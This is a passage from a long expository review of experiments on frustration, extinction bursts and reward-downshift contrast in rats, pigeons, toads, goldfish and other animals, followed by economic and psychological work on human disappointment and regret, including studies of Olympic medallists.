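Shahan also objects that the idea of frustration is too flexible. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner thought frustration made pigeons peck the key less, because it made them coo, flap and move about the cage. If frustration can explain both more and less pecking, a burst of pecking can't count as evidence for it without a more exact theory.

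### Testing the two explanations

Both explanations predict a bigger burst after a bigger reward, one because the animal has lost more and the other because it had been spending more time eating. Shahan and colleagues (2025), in *The extinction burst*, tested this in rats that got either one pellet or six for pressing a lever. The rats pressed more slowly for six pellets, but their pressing rose more in the first minute after the food stopped. The larger rise fits both explanations, and the slower pressing beforehand fits the idea that eating competes with pressing.

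Rats that had already lost one pellet had a smaller burst when they lost six, because their pressing fell faster. Shahan's model matched this only after the researchers extended it to include how animals learn that a reward has gone.

In a second experiment, Shahan and colleagues stopped rewarding lever presses with food and offered some of the rats food elsewhere, in portions of one or six pellets. Rats with no other food had a clear burst. Bursts were rarer and smaller in rats offered one pellet at a time, and rarer and smaller still in rats offered six. This fits the lower rate of bursts in patients whose therapists combine withholding the reward with another treatment. But the result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a rat that gets as much food as before, or more, has little reason to be frustrated.

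Toler's (2025) master's thesis, *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, comes closer to separating the effect of frustration from that of the time freed when animals stop eating. Rats and pigeons got food for every response, and then the food stopped. All of the animals seemed to show a burst of responding. Toler then left out the responses they made during time they would previously have spent eating, and none of the bursts remained. If frustration had made the animals work faster, some of the rise should have survived this correction. But the correction may have hidden some of it if the animals were most frustrated just when the food should have arrived.

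Toler's second experiment used only pigeons. The birds had more bursts when eating stopped suddenly, even if the signals that used to come with food continued. Bursts were weaker when the birds still got food, either for free or for a different response. That again fits both explanations, because these birds had lost less.

The results of *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) don't fit either explanation in its simplest form. Researchers gave 20 rats three pellets for every press and repeatedly stopped the food. The rats continued to have bursts of pressing each time the food stopped if a burst brought it back, but the bursts gradually disappeared if it didn't. The rats then learned a new way of getting food, and they had no burst when that stopped working.

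But losing food for a new response should free just as much time, and it seems it should be just as frustrating. Perhaps the rats had learned to recognise when food was gone for good, which would make V fall faster in Shahan's model and make the loss less surprising in Amsel's. The researchers conclude that bursts are learned. That seems right for the bursts that continued, since a rat that has learned that frantic pressing brings the food back has reason to press that way whether or not it is frustrated.

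The best remaining evidence for frustration is that people press harder, because free time can explain extra presses but not more forceful ones. Green and colleagues describe experiments that blocked people from a reward they were working towards. The closer people were to the reward, and the more effort they had already put in, the more frustrated they said they were and the more motivated they became. They also pressed harder after being blocked, and another group has replicated these effects.

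However, a calm person would also press harder on a button that doesn't seem to work. People can also press hard while the reward is still coming. In *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, which measured force in the first minute after the reward stopped, 3 of 10 people in the comparison groups briefly pressed very hard at the start of ordinary rewarded sessions, probably because they had just had a break.

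### Why the attacks are better evidence

Shahan's idea could apply to the attacks as well. A pigeon that has stopped eating also has more time to fight, and the nursery school children behaved much as this would predict, hitting the doll whenever they weren't earning pennies.

But free time doesn't explain the pigeons' attacks as well. The pigeons have free time for the whole period without food, yet their attacks are longest soon after the last meal and then fade. Learning easily explains why a burst of lever pressing fades, because the animal finds that the lever no longer brings food. It doesn't explain the fading attacks in the same way, because attacking never brought food. Free time alone also doesn't easily explain why the teenagers punched rather than responding in some other way.

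I think the attacks are some evidence that omission is aversive, mainly because pain also produces them and a drug that reduces anxiety removes most of them. The burst of lever pressing adds very little evidence. Its absence wouldn't show that the animal was untroubled either, since a frustrated animal might do something other than press the lever.

Even the attacks support only part of the argument that disappointment is unavoidable, because in nearly all of these experiments the reward stopped completely. A hungry pigeon that gets no food may be badly off by any standard, but the argument also covers good outcomes that fall short of expectations, such as getting 6 when expecting 10. The closest case is still Tinklepaugh's monkeys, which became aggressive when they found lettuce instead of banana.

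The strongest evidence on aggression comes from pigeons, but unlike rats in the double runway, pigeons don't respond more vigorously after a missed reward. So either they show frustration only by fighting, or their attacks have some other cause.

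## Do some animals learn from lost reward without frustration?

When a reward shrinks, toads usually reduce their responses only to the level of toads that always got the smaller reward. Rats given certain drugs or brain lesions also adjust this way. This is good evidence that an animal can correct its expectation without the extra reaction that makes intact rats refuse a smaller reward. It is weaker evidence that these animals don't mind the loss, because an animal could feel bad without showing that reaction.

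### Reversed contrast or indifference

An animal that shows no contrast after its reward is cut may not have noticed the difference. Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, therefore looks at what the animals did before the cut. If those given a larger reward learned faster or responded more than those given a small one, the size of the reward mattered to them. If their behaviour then falls only to the level of animals that always had the small reward, they show reversed contrast. If the two groups never differed, the experiment is uninformative.

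Papini suspects that journals used to reject studies with either outcome as failed experiments. Reversed contrast may therefore be underreported in mammals.

### Goldfish and turtles

*The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) describes an experiment in which goldfish struck a target to get worms. One group got 4 worms each time, another got 40, and a third got 40 and then 4. Fish that got 40 worms responded faster than fish that got 4. But the fish whose reward had dropped kept responding as if they were still getting 40.

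Papini counts this as reversed contrast, assuming that the fish would have slowed down eventually. But the fish showed no sign of learning, so this isn't a case of learning from lost reward. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would have cut its expectation from 40 to about 17 within ten trials. In another experiment, though, fish that couldn't see the reward until they had swum to it soon changed speed when the amount changed.

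Bitterman reports that goldfish also failed to show contrast when they swam for their reward, as did painted turtles in a runway. When food stops altogether, rats that used to get a large reward give up sooner than rats that used to get a small one. But goldfish trained with 40 worms kept going longer than those trained with 1 or 4, and turtles were also more persistent after a large piece of fish.

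Bitterman suggests that a reaction to the gap between expected and actual reward could cause both of the rat's peculiarities, since the gap is bigger when the lost reward is large. An animal without that reaction should show neither peculiarity, which fits the results for goldfish and turtles.

### Toads

The toad *Rhinella arenarum* lives on land and absorbs water through the skin of its belly. Experimenters can reward it with time in a bowl of water, then weigh it to see how much it absorbed. In a 1981 experiment, toads ran down a runway for enough water to add either 0.5 or 5 grams to their weight per session. When the reward dropped from the larger amount to the smaller, they adjusted without overshooting.

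In a 1995 experiment, toads had one trial a day, with either 1,280 or 80 seconds in water as the reward. When the longer time was cut to 80 seconds, neither the toads' running nor their water uptake fell below that of toads that had always had 80 seconds. The uptake result matters most because rats show contrast most reliably in drinking.

Muzio and colleagues made the reward worse instead of shorter by switching toads from pure water to a salt solution. They found reversed contrast again, although toads switched to some weaker solutions took up slightly less than the controls. That difference wasn't statistically significant.

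In 2022 the same laboratory reported contrast in toads. The researchers switched them from pure water to a salt solution that rehydrates them less. Toads given 5 minutes in the bowl changed their approach speed only gradually. Switched toads given 10 minutes approached more slowly and took up less water than toads that had always had the salt solution. The effect lasted through all 12 daily trials after the switch, whereas rats usually recover within a few sessions.

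Long periods in pure water may change how the toads' skin absorbs water, as the researchers acknowledge. The switched toads would then get less from the salt solution, and might approach it more slowly for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by soaking some toads in pure water away from the test box, which would have the same effect on their skin without giving them a reason to expect pure water in the box.

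Toads do learn quickly about things that harm them. According to Papini, toads immersed just once in a very salty solution, which draws water out of the body, avoided the place for the next 17 daily trials. When they couldn't escape the solution, their hearts sped up before immersion. So a general inability to learn from bad events doesn't explain why toads usually show no contrast. They react strongly to a negative reward but, with one doubtful exception, not to a positive reward that falls short.

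### Birds

Papini gave pigeons one trial a day, in which ten pecks at a key earned either 1 food pellet or 15. They learned faster when the reward was 15 pellets. When he cut the reward from 15 pellets to 1, they pecked more slowly but showed no contrast.

Starlings did show contrast in an experiment by Freidin, Cuello and Kacelnik (2009). For 15 trials, run 90 minutes apart and three to a day, the birds found mealworms in one of three cups. For the next nine trials, all three cups held turkey crumbs. The starlings ate fewer crumbs than birds that had always been given crumbs, and they switched between cups more. However, they probed the cup that used to hold the mealworms about as much as the other birds did.

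The two experiments differ in so many ways that species may not explain the different results. Researchers reduced the quantity of the pigeons' food and measured how the birds worked for it, but they reduced the quality of the starlings' food and measured how much the birds ate. The starlings could also have been looking for the mealworms, as Tinklepaugh's monkeys looked for their banana, and a searching bird eats less whether or not it is upset.

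Pigeons show one of the effects that Amsel attributed to frustration. In a runway experiment, some pigeons found 5 grams of grain on only half of their trials. When the food stopped, they hardly slowed down over 20 trials, while pigeons that had found grain every time gave up sooner. But drugs affect this persistence differently in rats and pigeons. Chlordiazepoxide removes it in rats but didn't in pigeons, while the dopamine blocker haloperidol removed it in pigeons but has no detectable effect on it in rats. The same behaviour may therefore come from different processes in the two animals, so persistence in pigeons is poor evidence that they feel what rats feel.

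### Opossums and other mammals

Every mammal that researchers have tested in the standard way seems to show contrast in some form. Opossums of two South American species that were switched from a 32 per cent sucrose solution to a 4 per cent one drank less of it than opossums that had always had 4 per cent. When the researchers repeated the downshift four times, the effect grew each time, and nobody knows why. In rats, repetition doesn't change the size of the effect. If the opossums had only been learning what to expect, the effect should have shrunk.

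Mice show contrast in the same test. Dogs switched from dried liver to ordinary dog food refused the dog food more often than dogs that had always had it, and they moved away from the experimenter. In another study, babies about three months old could make a mobile move by kicking. When the number of pieces fell from 10 to 2, they kicked more and fussed or cried. Crying is a more direct sign of distress than a drop in responding.

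The book chapter *Mechanisms Underlying Absolute and Relative Reward Value in Vertebrates* (2022) reports contrast in mammals, no contrast in goldfish, toads or turtles, and mixed results in birds. The toad experiment with longer access to water now complicates that summary.

Bitterman also points out a basic problem with comparing species. Nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or whether worms are worth as much to a goldfish as pellets are to a rat. He suggests varying the conditions widely within each species, because equal hunger matters less if an effect keeps appearing in one animal and never appears in another. Researchers have done this extensively only with rats. Even rats don't show contrast when they aren't very hungry, or when a long time passes between the large reward and the small one. So a species tested in only two or three ways may not have been tested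 under the right conditions.

### Rats that adjust gradually

Comparisons within one species avoid this problem. Rats running for sucrose adjust to a reduced reward without overshooting. Researchers have known this since the 1960s, and Papini calls it one of the most puzzling results in the field.

He suggests that rats may find it hard to anticipate exactly how sweet a solution will be, but they can anticipate whether sucrose will come at all. In one experiment, rats got a 30 per cent solution on the first of three runs and nothing on the second. They ran faster on the second run if the third always brought sucrose again. Nobody seems to have tried the same test with strong and weak sucrose. If rats failed it, their gradual slowing wouldn't show that they take a foreseen loss calmly, because they wouldn't have been expecting the stronger solution as they ran.

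Drugs and lesions can also remove the overshoot:

- Rats on chlordiazepoxide slowed down gradually in a runway where undrugged rats show contrast.
- Rats with lesions of the insular cortex, a region that processes taste among other things, reduced their drinking gradually.
- Lesions of the central part of the amygdala removed the sharp drop in drinking after a switch from 32 to 4 per cent sucrose. Rats that had always had 4 per cent drank as usual with the same lesions, so the damage hadn't simply made rats drink more.

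Researchers later confirmed the amygdala's role by temporarily silencing its cells with a drug that acts only on an engineered receptor. Diazepam, a drug related to chlordiazepoxide, also reduced contrast when researchers put it directly into the amygdala, but not into the hippocampus.

Memory loss could explain the insula result. A rat that can't remember how the old solution tasted can't compare it with the new one, so the lesion might remove the knowledge of a loss rather than the frustration. The amygdala result is harder to explain this way, because rats with that region silenced still drink less of one solution when they expect a better one, so they can evidently still compare the two.

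### Why anti-anxiety drugs work only on the second day

Chlordiazepoxide and diazepam are benzodiazepines, a family of anti-anxiety drugs. Rats given either drug before their second session with the weaker sucrose drink more of it than undrugged rats do. The drugs usually make no difference when given before the first session. The same is true of alcohol.

The drugs' effect seems to depend on the rat's experience of the weaker solution, not on the day. Benzodiazepines do work in the first session if the researchers lengthen it, or if the rat has been through downshifts before. Charles Flaherty, who ran many of these experiments, concluded that the drugs relieve a conflict between drinking the weaker solution and leaving to look for the better one, which begins only once the rat has tasted the weaker one.

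Something else must therefore cause most of the drop in the first session. One possibility is that the rat is looking for the stronger solution, and searching requires no aversive state. But searching can't explain the whole drop, because restrained rats also lick less. The other possibility is Amsel's primary frustration, the unlearned reaction to the missing reward, which might be unpleasant in a way that these drugs don't relieve. Barbiturates, an older type of sedative, do reduce the drop in the first session, but they could do so by relieving an unpleasant state or by dulling the rat's reaction to any change.

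The prediction error is largest when the rat first tastes the weaker solution. If the rat is only searching at that point, the aversive state comes later, when it returns to a place where it now expects to be disappointed. The size of a prediction error would then be a poor measure of how bad the loss is for the animal.

### Absolute and relative value

Papini and his colleagues explain these results with two mechanisms. An animal responds to absolute value when its behaviour settles at the level the current reward supports, so that a reward of 6 has the same effect whether or not the animal used to get 10. It responds to relative value when a reward of 6 has less effect after 10 than it would alone. Responding to absolute value requires only a corrected expectation, but they argue that responding to relative value also involves an emotional reaction to the loss. According to the 2022 chapter,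 absolute-value effects are the more general of the two across species.

The lesions and drugs remove the overshoot and leave the correction, which supports the claim that the processes are separable. So Premise 2, that shortfalls put a learner in a state it works to escape, can't be true of every possible learner, because one with only the correction could have negative prediction errors all its life without being frustrated by them. The premise could still be true of intact mammals.

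But two mechanisms are probably too few. Papini reports that damage to the nucleus accumbens removed contrast in running but not in drinking, while damage to the part of the thalamus that handles taste did the opposite. Lesions of the anterior cingulate cortex made rats recover more slowly from a downshift. Alcohol weakens contrast in drinking, but it makes rats stop sooner when the sucrose is removed entirely. If a single frustration process caused both the contrast and the stopping, alcohol should have made the rats persist longer.

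In rats, the overshoot depends on the ratio between the new reward and the old one, so it also doesn't follow the size of the prediction error in any simple way. A drop from 32 to 4 per cent sucrose should have a similar effect to a drop from 16 to 2 per cent, because the ratio is the same, although the first loss is twice as large in percentage points. The overshoot could still follow the prediction error if the rat's sense of value grows with the logarithm of the sugar concentration, because equal ratios then become equal differences.

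### Can an animal mind a loss without overshooting?

The made-up rat from the discussion of Amsel's theory, whose reward drops from 10 to 6, shows how this could happen. There, its urge to avoid counted in full against its urge to approach. Here it also counts for half, or for nothing:

| Trials after the drop | Avoidance counts for nothing | Avoidance counts for half | Avoidance counts in full |
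|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The rat in the middle column never falls below 6, so an experimenter would record reversed contrast. It has the same urge to avoid as the rat on the right, but the urge has less influence on its behaviour. With these numbers, the behaviour overshoots only if avoidance has more than 80 per cent of its full influence. An animal that doesn't overshoot may therefore have no aversive state, or one too weak to outweigh its interest in the reward.

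The rat in the middle column would adjust faster than the one on the left, but this difference would help only if the experimenter knew how fast the animal learns without frustration. A better test for toads would be the escape test that Daly used on rats. If toads learned to leave a place where the water had become saltier, while toads that had always had the salty water stayed, the loss would be aversive even though the toads' running showed no contrast.

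### Habits and the missing expectation

Goldfish and toads might also avoid frustration because they never expect a particular reward. Bitterman contrasts two theories of reward. In the older one, from Thorndike, reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and a large reward strengthens it more. The animal forms a strong or weak habit but doesn't anticipate anything. In the other theory, the animal learns what the reward is and comes to expect it.

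Goldfish that kept responding to the target at full speed after their reward was cut to a tenth seem to have acted out of habit. The toads' persistence also fits this explanation. They take longer to give up after more rewarded trials, and they give up sooner if weeks pass between the last reward and the test, as if the habit had faded.

A habit can still have a prediction error in the mathematical sense. If its strength is 10 and the new reward supports only 6, the update is −4 times the learning rate, as it would be for an expectation. So a toad that adjusts gradually has a negative prediction error and no visible frustration, which would make it a counterexample to premise 2. A defender of the premise can reply that disappointment requires an expectation that represents the reward to come, and that toads don't have one. But many simple learning programs store only a number for each situation,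 like the toad's habit, so the argument that all learners must be disappointed would no longer apply to them.

### Drugs, drinking and liking

Chlordiazepoxide removes the overshoot, but rats on the drug could be just as frustrated as before and only less inclined to act on it. Rats choose to drink more chlordiazepoxide after a downshift, which counts against this possibility, since a drug that changed only their outward behaviour would give them no reason to want it. But they make that choice after the session, and the drug may have a different effect when they take it beforehand.

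The opposite mistake is also possible, because an animal can take less of a reward without liking it less. In *Contrast and reinforcement in consumption*, Elizabeth Capaldi (not the E. J. Capaldi of the memory theory) and Sheffer gave rats one flavour of saccharin on days when they also got chocolate milk and another flavour on days when they didn't. The rats drank less saccharin on the chocolate-milk days, but when later given a choice, they preferred the flavour from those days. The chocolate milk may have made that flavour more attractive by association, and the rats were drinking less because a better drink was available, not because they had lost one. Still, the amount they drank was a poor measure of how much they liked the saccharin.

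An experiment that switched rats from sucrose to saccharin comes closer to testing a real loss. The rats drank less saccharin than controls for a long time. The fine pattern of their licking, which researchers use to judge how palatable a solution is, also suggested that they liked it less, but that effect faded much sooner. So for much of the time they were drinking less, the saccharin may have tasted about as good to them as it did to the controls.

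## Do people feel bad about good outcomes that fall short?

People who win something usually enjoy it less if they have just missed a bigger prize. It is harder to show that they feel bad. In the most direct experiment, students who won $8 when they could have won $32 rated their feelings as neutral on average, so some of them were probably displeased. Most of the other findings, including the famous one about Olympic silver medallists, show only that some winners are less pleased than others.

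### Disappointment and regret

Suppose a woman can take $16 or toss a coin that pays $32 for heads and $8 for tails. The toss is worth $20 on average. She tosses the coin and gets tails. Her $8 is $12 less than she expected, which may disappoint her. It is also $8 less than the $16 she turned down, which may make her regret her choice.

| Her choice | The coin | She gets | Against what she expected | Against the other choice |
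|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | Heads | $32 | +12 | +16 |
| Toss | Tails | $8 | −12 | −8 |
| Sure $16 | Heads | $16 | 0 | −16 |
| Sure $16 | Tails | $16 | 0 | +8 |

If she takes the $16 and the coin then lands on heads, she has reason for regret but not for disappointment, because she got what she expected. If somebody else had made her toss the coin, tails would disappoint her, but she would have no decision of her own to regret.

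Regret, unlike a prediction error, requires a person to find out or work out what the other choice would have led to. A learner that sees only the results of its own choices never does this, so the argument that learners must be disappointed doesn't show that they must feel regret.

### Theories of disappointment and regret

Economists brought these feelings into the theory of choice in the 1980s. David Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, observes that $10,000 may make someone much happier as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. He assumes that people feel elated in proportion to how far a result exceeds their expectation and disappointed in proportion to how far it falls short, and that a dollar of shortfall counts for more than a dollar of excess:

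- felt value = outcome + e × excess, if the outcome beats the expectation
- felt value = outcome − d × shortfall, if it falls short

If e is 0.25 and d is 0.5, heads feels like 32 + 3 = 35 to the woman who tosses the coin and tails feels like 8 − 6 = 2, an average of 18.5. She would therefore accept a sure $19 instead of a toss worth $20 on average, giving up a dollar to avoid the risk of disappointment.

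By the same formula, an $8 win that falls $12 short feels bad overall if d is more than two thirds. If d is lower, she is disappointed but still a little pleased.

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, propose a similar theory in which elation and disappointment are equally strong for equal gaps between outcome and expectation, but don't grow in proportion to the gap. Suppose the effect is the gap squared, divided by 20. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of $20 expects $18. Winning adds 0.2 to the felt value and losing subtracts 16.2, so the average felt value falls from 18 to about 16.6. With a 10 per cent chance of $20, the average rises from 2 to about 3.4. This person would therefore pay more than the expected winnings for the long shot and less for the near certainty.

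Bell had already treated regret in a similar way in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), as had Loomes and Sugden in the same year. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, use regret to explain a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. He asked people to make two choices:

1. $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people took the certain million.
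2. An 11 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people went for the $5 million.

No one who ranks options by the average value of their prizes would choose like this, whatever value they put on each prize. Both choices depend only on whether an 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so the answer should be the same both times.

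In Laciana and Weber's version of regret theory, people subtract something from each possible outcome if another option would have paid more on that draw:

felt value = u − k × g(u of the best option on that draw − u)

Here u is the value of a prize to the person, k is how much regret matters to them, and g turns the gap into an amount of regret. Loomes and Sugden had used g(x) = 1.25ˣ − 1 in one of their examples. If u is roughly the natural logarithm of the prize and k is 1, the averages come out as follows:

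| Option | Without regret | With regret |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 13.82 | 13.77 |
| Lottery with a 1 per cent chance of nothing | 13.84 | 13.63 |
| 11 per cent chance of $1 million | 1.52 | −1.51 |
| 10 per cent chance of $5 million | 1.54 | −0.75 |

Without regret, this person would pick the second option in each pair. With regret, the person takes the certain million, because drawing nothing after turning it down would feel so bad, but still tries for the $5 million in the other pair. This explanation assumes that the two lotteries in the second choice never win on the same draw. If the same draws won both, the person would prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and regret would not explain the puzzle.

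These theories explain why someone would pay to avoid disappointment or regret, but they don't show that a winner who falls short feels bad. These economists all inferred feelings from choices instead of measuring them, and people would also pay to avoid feeling merely less good.

### Asking people how a win feels

In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) showed students gambles as pie charts on a screen. A pointer spun and stopped on an amount of money won or lost. The students then rated how they felt, from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated).

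Decision affect theory, which they proposed to explain the ratings, starts from the value of the outcome and adds a comparison with the outcome the person missed. For a gamble with two outcomes, A and B, the feeling after getting A depends on

u(A) + d(u(A) − u(B)) × (1 − s)

where u is the value of an outcome to the person, s is how likely A seemed beforehand, and d is a function that turns the gap between the outcomes into disappointment or elation. A second formula converts the result into a rating. The factor 1 − s makes surprising outcomes count for more.

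This comparison is closely related to the prediction error. In the coin toss, the gap between tails and heads is 8 − 32 = −24. Multiplying it by the one-half chance of heads gives −12, which is also the prediction error, $8 minus the $20 she expected. For any gamble with two outcomes, the gap times the probability of the other outcome equals the prediction error. If d multiplies the gap by a constant, the theory amounts to the value of the outcome plus a multiple of the prediction error.

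In the first experiment, 67 students rated gambles in which the alternative to winning or losing was always zero. They gave a $56.70 win an average rating of 36 when it had been 94 per cent likely and 46 when it had been 9 per cent likely. A surprising win of $5.40 pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70, and most students individually showed this kind of reversal. Mellers and colleagues' fitted equation predicts a rating of about 21 for the $5.40 win if its chance was 9 per cent, and about 19 for the $9.70 win if its chance was 94 per cent.

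Both ratings are well above neutral. The winners had also got the better of the two possible outcomes, so none of them got less than they expected. The students who missed a large win and got nothing rated their feelings below neutral. But getting nothing isn't a good outcome, and this result resembles the animal experiments in which the food stops altogether.

In the second experiment, another 47 students played gambles in which both outcomes could be wins. On average, they rated an $8 win 26 if the alternative was losing $32, but 0 if the alternative was winning $32. They rated an $8 loss 3 if the alternative was losing $32, so winning $8 could feel slightly worse than losing $8.

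Students who won $8 after missing out on $32 gave an average rating of 0, which is neutral. Unless almost all of them chose 0, some must have chosen negative numbers, so some were probably displeased.

The fitted equation suggests that a different gamble would have pushed the average below neutral. Suppose the chance of winning $32 is 80 per cent and the chance of winning $8 is 20 per cent, so that the $8 is a worse shortfall. In the fitted equation, $8 has a value of 16.54, missing the better prize costs 41, and a 20 per cent chance feels like 33 per cent. The rating is then

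0.72 + 0.71 × (16.54 − 41 × 0.67) ≈ −7

The students played this gamble, but Mellers and colleagues report ratings of the $8 win only for even odds, so the −7 is only a calculation. For even odds, the same calculation gives −2, and the students' average was 0. The equation comes within 4 points of the other averages they quote for $8 and $32 outcomes. A rating somewhat below neutral is therefore a reasonable guess for the lopsided gamble, and it would be the clearest case of people feeling bad about a good outcome.

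It matters how good the $8 felt, because a weak pleasure is easier to cancel out. Each student rated well over a hundred outcomes, which the computer added to a running total. The students had been told to expect about $10 altogether, and everyone ended up with $12. An $8 win in the middle of such a series may feel more like a score in a game than like money in the hand.

The labels on the scale are another problem, because a student might choose −7 because they judged the $8 a let-down, without feeling bad about it. McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005) report in *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes* that a scale from "very very unhappy" to "very very happy" gave virtually identical results in earlier tests, which makes it less likely that the students were only judging the outcome.

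A rating of 0 could also reflect mixed feelings. McGraw and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Larsen and others, which found that people can have mixed feelings about disappointing wins. A student who was pleased about the $8 and annoyed about the $32 might choose 0 because a single scale can't record both feelings separately. Part of the student's experience would then be unpleasant, even though the experience as a whole was not.

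### Does the size of the gap matter?

When the students got nothing, they felt worse the larger the win they had missed. When they won or lost something, they were elated if they had got the better outcome and disappointed if they had got the worse one, but the size of the gap between the two hardly mattered. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people who get nothing may pay more attention to what they missed.

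The claim that every shortfall is unpleasant fits the second pattern better than it fits the rat experiments, in which stress hormones affected recovery from a large cut in reward but not from a small one. If the pattern held generally, winning $8 instead of $9 would hurt about as much as winning $8 instead of $32. That seems unlikely, and the researchers saw the pattern in two-outcome gambles that never paired two wins less than $8 apart. Laciana and Weber's model, which they fitted to Allais's puzzle, falls between the extremes because disappointment always grows with the gap, but more and more slowly. Regret in their model grows faster and faster.

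Mellers and colleagues also asked the students to choose between gambles, in a separate session about three days before or after the ratings. If people mainly wanted to avoid feeling bad, they would pick the gamble whose worst moment was least unpleasant. This rule predicted their choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.20. Picking the gamble that the theory predicted would feel better on average matched their choices much more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. The students seem to have accepted some disappointment in return for more pleasure overall.

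### Seeing what the other choice would have paid

Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov also studied regret in *Emotion-based choice* (1999). People chose between two gambles and sometimes saw the outcome of the one they had turned down as well as their own. They could then compare their result with both the outcome they had missed in their own gamble and the outcome of the other gamble.

*Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences* (Mellers, 2000) reviews results showing that people who imagined losing $8 expected to find it very painful if both other outcomes were $32 wins, and slightly pleasant if both were $32 losses. Regret usually had a bigger effect than disappointment, perhaps because people had control over their choice.

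Regret is another reason to think that a win can feel bad. Missing out on $32 within a gamble brought the average rating of an $8 win down to 0. If the gamble the student had turned down also paid $32, regret should push the rating below 0. Mellers writes in a footnote that a gain can feel like a loss when it dashes hopes of a larger one, but she gives no rating. However, displeasure that came mainly from regret would not support the argument about learners, which concerns only shortfalls from what they expected.

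### Silver and bronze medallists

The best-known real-life example comes from *When less is more* (Medvec, Madey and Gilovich, 1995). Students watched television footage of medallists at the 1992 Summer Olympics, taken right after their events and on the medal stand. On average, the students judged bronze medallists to be happier than silver medallists.

Medvec and colleagues explained this by the outcome each athlete could most easily imagine, which was winning gold for silver medallists and finishing fourth with no medal for bronze medallists. They used *Sports Illustrated*'s predictions to check whether silver medallists had simply expected more, and found no significant effect of the predicted finish.

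McGraw and colleagues repeated the study with footage of the 2000 Olympics and got a different result. Twenty-six students who had no interest in sport rated 90 silent clips from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy):

| Finish | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gold | 7.9 |
| Silver | 6.6 |
| Bronze | 6.3 |
| No medal | 4.3 |

Silver medallists looked slightly happier than bronze medallists in this study, but expectations also mattered. Athletes who did better than predicted looked happier, and bronze medallists who had not been expected to win a medal looked happier than silver medallists who had been expected to win gold. Finishing position explained about 23 per cent of the variation in the happiness ratings, and the gap between actual and predicted finish explained about 5 per cent.

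McGraw and colleagues suspect that the earlier study missed the effect of expectations because its predictions of the results were poor. Among silver and bronze medallists, predictions correlated with results at 0.25 in 1992 and 0.47 in 2000. But McGraw and colleagues had only 20 clips of silver medallists and 12 of bronze. Two of the bronze medallists had been expected to win silver but looked unusually happy, which fits Medvec's explanation.

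Another difficulty is that silver medallists in sports such as boxing have just lost the final, while bronze medallists in some other sports, such as basketball, have just won a match. McGraw and colleagues left these cases out. When these cases were also left out of the 1992 data, bronze medallists still looked happier than silver medallists, but by a smaller margin.

Scientific American's *Why Bronze Medalists Are Happier Than Silver Winners* describes a study of athletes' faces that may have the same difficulty. Gold and bronze winners were more likely than others to show a Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth and is associated by scientists with real enjoyment. The researchers photographed or watched the athletes at the end of their matches, when a silver medallist would normally have just lost.

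None of this shows that silver medallists feel bad on the whole. On a scale from 1 to 10, with a midpoint of 5.5, the silver medallists in the 2000 footage averaged 6.6, and only those without a medal fell below the midpoint. An athlete who doesn't smile with the eyes may be unhappy, tired, or only moderately pleased. The ratings were also strangers' guesses at the athletes' feelings, based on their faces.

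Individual athletes can be disappointed with a medal, as Marion Jones said she was with her bronze in the long jump in 2000, an event she had expected to win. The silver medallists with the highest expectations were probably the unhappiest too, but an average over all of them doesn't show how many such athletes there were.

When McGraw and colleagues asked another 77 students to imagine athletes' feelings, the students thought silver medallists would be elated unless the athletes had expected gold. This shows what people believe about disappointment, and those beliefs may come partly from their own experience.

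### Grades, tests and bonuses

In laboratory gambles, the experimenter decides what people can expect. Mellers and McGraw studied expectations that form in ordinary life by asking psychology students to predict their course grade. The next term, the students reported their actual grade and how they felt about it. Students who got a C after expecting a lower grade felt better than students who got a B after expecting a higher one.

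Such a comparison doesn't show that the students with a B were unhappy, since they may have been mildly pleased and the others delighted. Students who form different expectations also differ in other ways. Those who expect an A may care more about grades, and would then feel worse about a B than other students even if they had all expected the same grade.

An experiment by McGraw and colleagues removes this second problem. They gave 126 students a practice test and told some of them, at random, that they had scored in the top 10 per cent or only slightly above the middle. On the real test, a score in the top 10 per cent would earn $7, and lower scores $3, $2 or nothing. The researchers then told each student that they had won either $3 or $2, regardless of their answers.

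Students who won $2 after a practice result led them to expect nothing felt better than students who won $3 after being led to expect $7. Among the $3 winners, 74 per cent of those led to expect $7 thought they could have done better, against 58 per cent of those led to expect nothing. Students who had been told nothing about their practice test were happier with $3 than with $2. Medvec's explanation would predict the opposite, because $2 is just above nothing while $3 is just below $7.

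The money and the practice result each explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in feeling, so much of it came from other factors. A student who learns that they did worse than on the practice test may be upset about their ability rather than the missing $4. Neither the experiment on tests nor the one on grades is good evidence that people find a good outcome unpleasant, but together they are strong evidence that expectations can make it less pleasant.

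People still feel that pleasure when they expect to succeed. In a spelling test that Mellers describes, students said how confident they were in each answer before learning whether it was right. Correct answers felt good, and surprising correct answers felt only slightly better. The students were overconfident, so their successes pleased them a little less than they could have, and their failures hurt more.

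*Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2011), a book chapter that shares its title with Bell's article, opens with a $5,000 bonus that delights an employee who expected none and disappoints one who expected $10,000. The example is plausible, but the chapter offers it only as an illustration. To study real bonuses, researchers would need to ask employees before the announcement what they expected, and afterward whether the bonus left them feeling bad or only less good than their colleagues.

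### Is the expected outcome neutral?

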